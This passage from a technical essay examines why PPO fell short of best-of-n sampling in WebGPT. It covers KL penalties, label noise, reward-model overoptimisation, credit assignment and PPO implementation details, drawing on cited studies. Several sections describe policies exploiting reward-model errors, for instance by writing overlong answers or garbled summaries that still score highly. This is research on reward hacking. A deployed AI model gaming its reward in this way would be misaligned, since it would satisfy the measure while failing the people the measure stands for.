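If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 12, the relative error is 0.5. The rule limits it to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2% per update and would take 35 updates to double. This slow response prevents an unusual estimate from one batch from abruptly changing training, but a policy that drifts quickly can get far past its target before the penalty grows enough to stop it.

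*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* describes a run in which PPO did move too far. With an adaptive penalty whose coefficient started at 0.05, PPO improved for a while, then lost reward midway through training because the policy had moved so far from the starting model that the penalty outweighed the reward. PPO without any penalty reached a higher reward, though at a much higher divergence, so in this case the penalty itself made training less stable.

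Controlling the divergence also requires measuring it, which is difficult. Teams estimate it from a limited number of samples, and Gui and colleagues warned that an optimiser may learn to exploit errors in the estimate. They also found that the estimate could miss obvious changes. Some models trained directly on preference pairs had win rates similar to that of Gui and colleagues' own model but nearly doubled the average answer length, and the estimated divergence did not reflect how much lengths varied. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids the problem because $n$ limits the divergence without any measurement.

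Recent work offers ways to adjust the penalty without repeating the whole training run. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) builds on a property of the exponential optimum. If $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy for coefficient $\beta$, then the best policy for $\beta/\lambda$ is

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

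Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, and the optimal policy under the current penalty gives the better one 88%. Halving the penalty would raise that to 98%, and doubling it would lower it to 73%. The method uses this relationship to choose a separate penalty for each training example in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The relationship is exact only for an optimal policy, so it would have been a poor guide for a PPO run that stopped as early as WebGPT's.

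Soft best-of-n sampling, which requires no training, draws $n$ answers and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Depending on how strongly the odds favour high scores, the method ranges from a single ordinary draw to full best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds how far the result can be from the exponential optimum for a given $n$. A team can therefore approximate this optimum, which is the exact solution of the penalised objective, and compare a PPO policy with it.

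Some teams that train models to reason have dropped the penalty. DAPO, the PPO variant with a higher upper clipping limit, leaves it out because a policy must move far from its starting model to learn to write long chains of reasoning. Unlike WebGPT, DAPO bases its rewards on checking final answers, so it has no learned reward model to over-optimise.

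## Was the reward signal too noisy to train against?

PPO in WebGPT learned only from the reward model's scores, which people have called "noisy" for three reasons. Labellers often disagreed about which answer was better, so the reward model was trained on inconsistent choices. It may also have scored answers inaccurately when they were unlike those the labellers had compared, which can happen even with consistent labels. Finally, even an accurate score for a whole browsing session doesn't show which of its dozens of actions raised or lowered the score. These problems have different remedies, and not all of them hurt PPO more than best-of-n sampling.

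### How noisy were the labels?

Comparing two WebGPT answers took a labeller about ten minutes. The labeller rated the trustworthiness of the references, marked how well they supported each claim, and then gave an overall verdict. Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on that verdict, reduced to better, worse or equal. Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with researchers 74% of the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual range for such projects as 60–75%, so WebGPT's labels were among the more consistent.

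An agreement rate of 73% doesn't mean that 27% of the labels were wrong. Ignore ties, and suppose that each labeller picks the majority's answer with the same probability $q$ on every pair. Two labellers agree if both pick it or both miss it:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.84.$$

About 16% of labels would then differ from the majority view. A reward model trained on many comparisons can average out much of this disagreement. A standard rule of thumb is that random label flips at rate $e$ multiply the number of comparisons needed by $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is about 2.2 here. WebGPT's 16,000 training comparisons would then be about as informative as 7,400 clean ones.

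Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels and found that reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, then improved with more data. WebGPT was probably well past that threshold, although its answers were harder to judge. Labellers preferred the answers its reward model picked from 64 candidates 68% of the time, which confirms that the model had learned something useful.

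### What independent noise can and can't do

Suppose the reward model's score $\hat X$ equals an answer's true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. If both are normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[\hat X]\big).$$

If quality and error have equal variances, half of any gain in score reflects a real gain in quality. If the error's variance is three times that of quality, a quarter does.

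Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and best-of-64 selects the answer with the highest reward score. If the scores have no error, selection raises quality by 2.34. If they have an error with the same variance as true quality, their standard deviation is 1.41, so the winner's score is 3.31 above average and its true quality is 1.65 above average. The noise reduces the gain by about 30%, but the selected answers are still much better than a typical one.

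The fraction is always positive, so a higher score means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues used this to show that noise of this kind can't produce the fall in quality they observed. The proof holds only if quality is normally distributed and the error is either normally distributed or confined to a narrow range. If a few answers receive very large errors, the highest scores may mostly reflect those errors, and the expected quality of the top-scoring answers can drop back towards the average.

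The formula also doesn't explain why PPO would do worse than best-of-n. Best-of-n selects answers using only their scores, and the exact solution of PPO's objective reweights them the same way, so at any given score both return the same mix of good answers and answers that scored well by luck. An actual PPO run can behave differently because it learns what high-scoring answers have in common. If it learns a feature that the reward model consistently overrates, the error is no longer independent noise.

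Noise could still slow PPO down. An error with the same variance as quality doubles the variance of the scores, so PPO would need roughly twice as many samples for an equally reliable update. Best-of-n makes no updates, so it avoids this slowdown.

A later experiment suggests that PPO can tolerate quite inaccurate reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on picking the one correct answer out of four, then used them for both PPO and best-of-16 sampling. Both methods started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open supervised model from the Allen Institute for AI. Nine reward models came from the same model family as the policy and were trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but the PPO policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on a set of standard tests, up from 54.1 for the starting model. Best-of-16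 results varied more, from 48.0 to 53.8, on a different set of tests.

PPO improved slightly, to 56.4, even with a reward model that had been damaged by deliberately reversed labels and had a benchmark score of 42. The team reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which hides any later decline and probably makes the PPO results look more uniform than they were. Still, there was no sign that PPO needed a more accurate reward model than best-of-n did.

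### Answers unlike the training data

A reward model trained on consistent labels can still misjudge answers unlike any it has seen. Gao and colleagues gave the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It may learn that longer is better at any length, so a policy can raise its score by writing answers far longer than any in the data, even as they get worse. They thought errors of this kind were the main cause of the fall in quality in their experiments, and saw visually similar results in WebGPT's browsing environment.

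*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already described the problem in Atari games. When a new agent was trained from scratch against a reward model that was no longer being updated, the reward model's estimate of its performance kept rising while the agent's actual game score fell sharply.

The comparisons used to train WebGPT's reward model came from an improvised mix of models, mostly supervised ones and best-of-n systems. Nakano and colleagues had collected many of these comparisons to evaluate earlier versions and reused them to save data. Best-of-n therefore returned answers similar to those in the reward model's training data, while PPO could move towards answers that were rare in it.

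The reward model's training questions also differed from PPO's. A tenth of PPO's questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions, but only 134 of the reward model's 21,548 comparisons (0.6%) used TriviaQA questions, so the reward model had little chance to learn what people wanted from trivia answers. This mismatch alone probably did limited harm, because the other nine-tenths of PPO's questions came from ELI5, as did nearly all the comparisons.

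*D2PO* (2024) tested whether a fixed reward model stayed accurate as training changed the policy. The researchers sampled pairs of the policy's current answers and checked whether the reward model ranked them in the same order as the true reward. On most tasks its accuracy fell, at times to about 50%, no better than chance.

Accuracy might have fallen partly because a better policy produces answers of similar quality, which any judge would find harder to rank. But a reward model that the team kept updating was often more accurate than the fixed one on these answers, so unfamiliarity was at least part of the problem. The policies learned from preference pairs with a method related to DPO, so the result doesn't show how fast accuracy would fall under PPO.

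Malik and colleagues tested PPO and best-of-n with reward models that didn't match the policy. Some were built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but different later training. Others were built on Tulu but trained only on Skywork, a collection of comparisons whose prompts differ from those used for PPO. Each range covers two reward models.

| Reward model built on | Comparisons used | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
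|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 (one model) | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama | Tulu | 69.4 (one model) | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different tests, so figures are comparable only within a column. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the starting model's answers, but PPO gained little from them. The one with the highest benchmark score raised the PPO policy's score from 54.1 to just 54.5. Weakening the KL penalty didn't remove the problem.

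So a reward model can be excellent for best-of-n and nearly useless for PPO, as the WebGPT hypothesis predicts. The cases differ, however, because WebGPT's reward model started from the same supervised model as its policy, and any mismatch would have been in the answers it learned from. Malik and colleagues didn't establish why the Llama-based models failed, though they found reward models slightly favour text from their own model family.

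### Retraining on fresh answers

If the problem is that the reward model misjudges unfamiliar answers, labelling some of the policy's own answers and retraining the reward model on them should help. Anthropic did this roughly every week for its assistant, but changed too many other things at the same time to isolate the effect.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) isolated overoptimisation in a simulation. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO against much smaller reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and ran PPO again.

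In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the starting model. By the fourth round, policies stayed above the starting model's quality even at large distances, as long as each round of PPO restarted from the supervised model. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but that also gave it four times as much data.

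Reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse and clearly improved the results, although they had no more data than in the first round. Fresh answers therefore helped even without a larger dataset. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

A policy that had over-optimised in one round usually stayed bad, even with fresh feedback, when the team continued training it in the next round instead of restarting. This was partly because the policy had lost entropy and no longer produced enough different answers.

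Wolf and colleagues didn't test best-of-n, and the benefits of fresh comparisons were clearest at distances of 50 nats or more, while WebGPT's largest policy stopped at about 12 nats. Distances aren't directly comparable between a small instruction-following model and a large one that browses the web. Still, the simulation is stronger evidence that fresh comparisons prevent a collapse than that they would have closed WebGPT's gap.

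### Using several reward models

Retraining needs more labels. Coste and colleagues avoided this by training five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models tend to give similar scores to familiar answers, so when their scores for an answer differ, those scores may be unreliable.

They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. In this example, one reward model greatly overrates answer A:

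| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 3.2 | 1.40 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B | 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 1.20 |

The mean favours A, while the two cautious rules favour B.

The researchers tested these rules on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, again using a larger reward model in place of people. They ran every test twice, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels reversed. That is more noise than the 16% estimated above for WebGPT.

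For best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the combined scores improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result from a single reward model. The cautious rules eliminated over-optimisation with both clean and noisy labels, while taking the mean eliminated it only with clean labels.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With a single reward model and noisy labels, PPO needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

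When PPO maximised the mean score of the five reward models, the variance between their scores almost tripled during training with clean labels and rose about 2.5 times with noisy ones. PPO was moving towards answers that the reward models scored less consistently, even when the labels contained no mistakes.

Five reward models trained on the same comparisons can also make the same error, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a score is right. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects overrated answers directly. Its method repeatedly finds the answers that best-of-n would choose and trains the reward model to lower their scores relative to ordinary answers, while still requiring it to fit the human comparisons, so an answer keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it.

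On Reddit summaries, correcting the reward model raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. With the corrected model, PPO also produced good summaries without a KL penalty, even though it moved far from the original data. This supports the previous section's conclusion that moving far from the data is dangerous mainly because the reward model becomes unreliable.

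### How far could 16,000 comparisons go?

Every method considered so far is limited by what the comparisons reveal about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, and the KL divergence from the starting model, $K$. They found that it grows roughly as

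$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

In their theoretical model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. No policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the square-root limit from the previous section. The other part comes from counting the answers compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other answers, so a policy can do no better than find the best of those $2pM$. The best of $m$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average, so the gain grows very slowly with more data.

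This limit applies to both PPO and best-of-n, and it keeps the same form when labels are noisy. Noise changes how close a real method can get to the limit, but not how fast the attainable gain grows.

The researchers tested the prediction on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each reward model trained on these labels, they found the number of draws at which best-of-n reached its highest true quality. With clean labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97–99% of the variation in that peak. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, it explained 95–96%.

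A plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. The evidence that gains grow slowly is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted sampled answers to approximate the ideal solution of PPO's objective, but they didn't train any policies with PPO or use human labels.

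As an illustration, suppose the data set a limit of $\log 16{,}000$, or about 9.7 nats. Best-of-64 in WebGPT, at about 3.17 nats, would be limited by its small distance from the starting model. PPO, at 12 nats, would be limited by the data, and going beyond 9.7 nats would bring no further gain. PPO's attainable gain would still be about $\sqrt{9.7/3.17}\approx 1.75$ times that of best-of-64, so a shortage of comparisons wouldn't explain why PPO did worse.

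That conclusion depends on unknown constants. If only one answer in 1,000 were relevant to a given prompt, $\log(1+2pM)$ would be about 3.5, and the comparisons would support hardly any more optimisation than best-of-64 did. Nearly all of PPO's extra distance would then be useless. Real reward models also generalise from one question to another, but this model excludes that by assuming the qualities are independent.

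Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would have improved results slowly in either case. By the square-root law, going from 16,000 to 32,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by about 3.5%. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. The theory assumes that researchers choose the pairs in advance, so it doesn't predict how much more they could gain by comparing the policy's latest answers.

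### One score for a whole browsing session

Suppose WebGPT runs a search, opens a useless page, goes back, opens a good page and quotes it, and its answer receives a high score. Plain REINFORCE makes every action in the session more likely, including opening the useless page. Working out which actions led to the high score is called the credit-assignment problem.

The mistakes average out over enough sessions, because opening useless pages lowers the score on average, but this can take a very large number of sessions. If 50 browsing actions contribute equally and independently to the score, 98% of the variation in the score comes from actions other than the one being judged. Learning the effect of one action then takes about 50 times as many sessions as it would if that action had its own score.

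A value function is meant to solve this problem by giving each action its own signal, and WebGPT relied heavily on the value function's predictions to assign credit to early actions. With $\lambda=0.95$, the prediction error at the end of a session has a weight of only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, in the advantage of an action 50 steps earlier. The rest of the credit must come from changes in the value function's predictions along the way. If those predictions were poor, an early search that made a good answer possible would have received little credit. The paper doesn't report how accurate they were.

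Nakano and colleagues found a partial remedy. After each full session, they had the policy write 15 more answers from the same references and trained on those too. Answering took far fewer steps than browsing but affected the score at least as much, so each extra answer gave PPO a lot to learn from for few extra steps. With this change, PPO needed about half as many samples to make the same progress.

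The extra answers taught the policy to write better from the references it had, but they gave no further feedback on its browsing, because each was a separate episode that began after browsing had ended. If a session has 50 browsing steps and each answer takes four completions, the largest PPO run contained only about 10,000 browsing sessions, each with a single score for all 50 browsing decisions.

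Best-of-n avoids the credit assignment problem because it only has to select the finished session with the best answer, without identifying which action made the difference. Credit assignment is therefore a plausible reason why PPO in particular fell short in WebGPT.

But it can't explain GopherCite's results. GopherCite's policy had no browsing decisions to learn, and its single answers still fell well short of the best of 64 answers from the supervised model.

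## Were hyperparameters and implementation details to blame?

The last explanation Nakano and colleagues gave for WebGPT's result was that PPO, unlike best-of-n sampling, needs hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which scales each update. Bad settings can make a sound algorithm look weak, as can small code details that a paper barely mentions.

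### What control tasks had already shown

By 2020, experiments with simulated robots had provided good evidence that PPO's scores depended heavily on implementation details. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the older algorithm that PPO simplifies. TRPO explicitly limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update, whereas PPO clips probability ratios. PPO had scored better, and researchers generally credited the clipping.

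The team found nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out, and that the TRPO code lacked. For example, the code divided rewards by a running estimate of their spread, lowered the learning rate during training, and used a particular method to set the networks' initial weights. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the additions, the team ran both PPO and TRPO with and without them, training at least 80 agents for each average score.

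| Task | PPO with additions | PPO without | TRPO with additions | TRPO without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 2,791 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 1,030 | 586 |

The usual comparison was between PPO with the additions and TRPO without them. On Hopper, PPO leads by 470 points in that comparison but by only 99 when neither algorithm has the additions, so they account for about four-fifths of the lead. On Walker2d, they account for all of it. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beats PPO by a wide margin. Removing PPO's clipping also hurt performance less than removing the additions did.

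Engstrom and colleagues then tested every combination of four additions on two tasks, with five random seeds and a range of learning rates. Reward scaling, the falling learning rate and the special initial weights each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five control tasks to study over 50 design choices. When they set every choice at random, the agents barely learned, so they varied one group of related choices at a time, together with the learning rate, and kept the rest at good defaults. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of the scores it produced, which is roughly the score someone would get by trying 20 random configurations and keeping the best.

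The learning rate had a very strong effect, although one default value worked well on every task. The policy's initial behaviour also had a surprisingly large effect. Starting with smaller weights in its last layer raised the Humanoid score by 66%. Some choices helped on one task and hurt on another. Normalising the value function, for instance, was crucial on two tasks but made performance on Walker2d considerably worse. Clipping changes in the value function's predictions, one of the nine additions in OpenAI's code, hurt performance at every threshold the team tried.

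These experiments show that a single PPO score, from one implementation and one set of hyperparameters, is weak evidence of what the algorithm can do. They don't suggest that PPO is a poor algorithm, since its clipped objective still did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth.

It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. The agents in both studies were small networks that started from random weights, while an RLHF policy starts as a language model that already writes well, so the result about initial weights has no direct counterpart in RLHF. Reward scaling and learning rates do, but we can't infer from a 20% higher score on Walker2d how many more labellers would prefer an answer.

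### How thoroughly did WebGPT's team tune PPO?

Nakano and colleagues reported that most of PPO's hyperparameters did not need tuning and that the learning rate was generally the most important one that did. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that PPO fell short because it needs tuning. If both statements are right, PPO must have fallen short because of the few settings that did matter, or because of how the team chose them.

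The team set each learning rate as a multiple of the one used in pretraining. For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised training on the demonstrations used a tenth of the pretraining rate ($6\times10^{-6}$). PPO used 0.004 times the pretraining rate ($2.4\times10^{-7}$), which is 25 times smaller than the supervised rate. The PPO rate was lower partly because the GPUs couldn't hold minibatches of the usual size, so the team split each batch into 16 times as many pieces. A gradient averaged over a sixteenth of the data is about four times as noisy, and the team found that dividing the learning rate by four easily compensated for the extra noise.

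Each PPO iteration took several hours because the team kept the default amount of data per iteration. Smaller iterations would have been faster, but the policy would have changed too little within each one for clipping to have much effect. The largest run stopped after 18 iterations, or $18\times128=2{,}304$ gradient updates. If each iteration took four hours, the run lasted three days, and each additional learning rate tested for a full run would have added three more.

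Human evaluations were noisy and expensive, so the team used them sparingly. They compared a couple of KL budgets this way, but chose PPO's other settings mainly by the reward model's score at a given KL divergence. They also put less effort into tuning the two smaller models. Choosing settings by reward model score is risky, particularly for PPO, because a learning rate that leads the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes can score higher than one that leads it to better answers.

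Some PPO runs also had a bug. During reward-model training, the team kept a running average of the network's weights and used the average as the final model, but PPO runs with the 760-million- and 13-billion-parameter reward models mistakenly used the latest weights. Best-of-n sampling used the average, so the two methods were optimising against slightly different reward models at those sizes, and PPO probably had the worse one. The bug didn't affect the 175-billion-parameter model, so it can't explain why PPO fell behind best-of-64 at that size.

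### Tuning the starting model

Tuning the baseline mattered too. Much of PPO's original lead over the supervised model disappeared once Nakano and colleagues tuned that model's training length and sampling temperature.

Researchers usually stop supervised training when the model predicts held-out demonstrations best. The team instead sampled answers and checked their reward-model scores, which usually kept improving after that point. They settled on two passes through the data for the smallest model, five for the middle one and three for the largest. A team that followed the usual rule would probably have trained a weaker supervised model and credited PPO with the difference.

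This makes any large gain over a supervised model hard to interpret unless the researchers tuned both. It also means that best-of-n sampling involves some tuning, since its results depend on the starting model's training, the temperature and the number of answers. But changing the last two takes little compute. A new temperature only requires generating new answers, whereas a new PPO learning rate requires another training run.

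### What a PPO sweep would have cost

Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project shows how this difference in compute affected tuning. They tried at least seven learning rates each for the supervised and reward models. They also trained three to ten versions of the reward models with different random seeds and kept the best. For PPO, they chose the learning rates using a little experimentation and a rough extrapolation from model size.

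Each PPO run on the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, so trying seven learning rates would have taken about 2,240. A search over 20 configurations, the budget Andrychowicz and colleagues assumed when they judged each option, would have taken about 6,400 GPU-days, or more than two months on 100 GPUs. Tests on smaller models or shorter runs would have used less compute, but the best settings may change with model size and training length.

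Ziegler and colleagues had used a single network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues tested this important design choice and found that separate networks reached a clearly higher reward. Separate networks prevent the value function's early updates from damaging the pretrained policy.

Separate networks let the value function start from the reward model's weights, so some of the benefit in the test may have come from this better start rather than from separation itself. The test also measured reward, not human preference. Still, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that separate networks did better on four of their five control tasks, so the result probably isn't specific to summarization.

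This detail can't explain WebGPT's gap, because Nakano and colleagues also used separate networks. They did so for simplicity and thought shared networks were worth exploring further.

Stiennon and colleagues also got better RL results when they stored the weights as 32-bit numbers, so they used that format for all their RL runs. However, they had trained the supervised summarisation models with 16-bit weights and forgot to correct for this in the human evaluations. The mismatch gave PPO a slight advantage, which they estimated was smaller than the gain from making the supervised model 20% larger. That is far too small to explain why a PPO policy beat a supervised model ten times larger.

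### Did the size of the vocabulary make PPO unstable?

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, but most RL algorithms for discrete actions were designed for far fewer options. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) suspected that this was a core reason training language models with RL was unstable. If so, the problem would lie in PPO itself, and tuning would not fully fix it.

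Their remedy, natural language policy optimization (NLPO), is PPO with most of the vocabulary blocked at each step. NLPO keeps an older copy of the policy, which it refreshes at regular intervals. Before each token, it ranks the vocabulary by the copy's probabilities and keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold $p$. The current policy can choose only from that set.

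Suppose the copy gives five tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. With $p=0.9$, NLPO keeps the first three, which add up to 0.92, and blocks the other two. If the current policy has the same probabilities, it samples those three tokens with probabilities of about 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. With $p=1$, NLPO blocks nothing and is the same as PPO.

The researchers tested both algorithms on seven tasks, including summarisation and translation, using language models with 117 or 220 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a film review as positively as possible, and the reward was a classifier's score of how positive the text was. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when the text is easier for another language model to predict and therefore, roughly, more natural.

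| Training method | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 |
| PPO without discounting | 0.651 | 41.0 |

NLPO beat PPO by only 0.009, and PPO scored slightly higher when both started from a supervised model, as in RLHF. But in the wider results, human raters placed NLPO ahead of PPO on all five tasks they judged when both algorithms followed supervised training. On two of those tasks, they rated PPO's text below that of the supervised model it started from.

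NLPO's better results only weakly support the idea that a large vocabulary was the problem. NLPO reduces the number of available tokens, but it also ties the policy to a recent version of itself, and Ramamurthy and colleagues thought this constraint was the main reason for the improvement. Stricter token limits also lowered the sentiment score, to 0.588 at $p=0.5$ and 0.579 at $p=0.1$, when they might have raised it if having fewer tokens was what helped. However, limits that strict may also have blocked good words. A pretrained model already gives almost no probability to most of its vocabulary, so in practice it chooses among far fewer tokens than the full vocabulary contains.

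The discount factor, an ordinary hyperparameter, made a larger difference than the blocking did. Ramamurthy and colleagues normally set it to 0.95, so a reward at the end of the text counts 5% less for each step back towards the beginning. Without discounting, PPO's perplexity rose from 33.8 to 41.0. Both OpenAI teams trained without discounting, but a factor of 0.95 might not have helped them. At the first token of a 48-token summary, the final score would have only 9% of its weight, and the opening of a summary matters as much as the end.

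### Reproducing the summarisation results

The best evidence on which details matter in RLHF comes from a later attempt to rebuild OpenAI's summarisation system. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same Reddit data. They repeated every stage with four random seeds and used GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

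*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* used one learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, for supervised training, the reward model and PPO at every model size, and ran no sweeps. Even so, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO policy beat the human ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO also beat the supervised model at every summary length. So on this task, PPO worked well without a learning-rate search, provided that the code was correct.

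Getting the code right took some effort, and Huang and colleagues listed 25 implementation details. Several concern the special token that marks the end of a text. Texts in a batch vary in length, so programmers fill the gaps with padding tokens, which training ignores. A common shortcut is to use the end token for padding too. Training then ignores the real end tokens as well, so the model doesn't learn to stop. The team observed that such models often kept writing, which could worsen RLHF's tendency towards long answers.

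The reward model depends on the end token too. It produces a number at every token, but its training makes only the number at the end token meaningful. In one of the team's examples, a summary ended with the words "leave me alone?" followed by the end token. The reward model's output was −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token, which is the correct score. Code that read the number three tokens too early would give PPO −3.93, a score for a very poor summary.

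A summary that reaches the length limit without an end token has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave these summaries a fixed reward of −1, as they believed OpenAI had done. This teaches the policy to finish within the limit only if −1 is lower than the scores finished summaries usually get, which isn't guaranteed because the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If finished summaries scored around −3, a policy could raise its reward by never producing an end token.

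The team therefore followed OpenAI in shifting the reward scale before starting PPO so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The shift can be large, since the average validation score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the four 2.8-billion-parameter reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. Without the adjustment, the same score of −1 could have been a harsh penalty in one run and a mild one, or even a bonus, in another.

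Dropout causes a different kind of failure. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which often helps supervised learning but makes the same network give slightly different probabilities each time. PPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy sampled it. Suppose the policy samples a word with probability 0.10 and, before any update, dropout makes the same network return 0.13. The ratio is 1.3 instead of 1. If the word has a positive advantage, PPO clips the ratio and learns nothing from the word, although the policy hasn't changed. Dropout also makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues switched dropout off, and Ramamurthy and colleagues found that training often diverged when they left it on.

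Reward rescaling is another setting that can appear to change quality. Some PPO code rescales the rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation. When Huang and colleagues did this, their policies won fewer comparisons but also wrote shorter summaries. Among summaries of similar length, the policies trained with and without rescaling did about equally well, so the overall win rate alone would have suggested that rescaling made PPO worse at summarising.

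Correct code didn't guarantee a good policy. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs ended about 50 and 85 nats from the starting model. They reached a higher total reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, so PPO had successfully optimized its objective. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some consisted of long strings of words without spaces.

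The reward models were probably at fault. The 1-billion-parameter models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, while the two larger sizes agreed on 73% and 77%. A better optimiser would not have fixed these runs, and might have produced the bad summaries sooner.

### Would better PPO have closed the gap?

PPO is sensitive to its settings and code. It is much harder to establish whether this sensitivity caused the early results, because the studies of PPO's details didn't use best-of-n sampling as their baseline. Engstrom et al. and Andrychowicz et al. worked on control tasks. Ramamurthy et al. and Huang et al. mainly compared PPO with supervised models, which PPO had already beaten in the early experiments when each model gave one answer.

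WebGPT made the more demanding comparison by using best-of-n sampling with both the PPO policy and the starting model. PPO brought little benefit, but WebGPT tested only one PPO configuration per model size. Reinforcement learning kept a lead on GopherCite's ELI5 questions and in Sparrow's preference tests when several answers were sampled from each model, but both papers used A2C rather than PPO. None of these results therefore shows a well-tuned PPO policy outperforming its starting model at the same $n$.

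PPO, using a single answer per prompt, scored above best-of-1,024 in AlpacaFarm and above best-of-16 in Kirk and colleagues' tests on general instructions, so it doesn't always lose to best-of-n. But these experiments differed from WebGPT in their tasks and reward models as well as their PPO settings, so they don't show that tuning made the difference.

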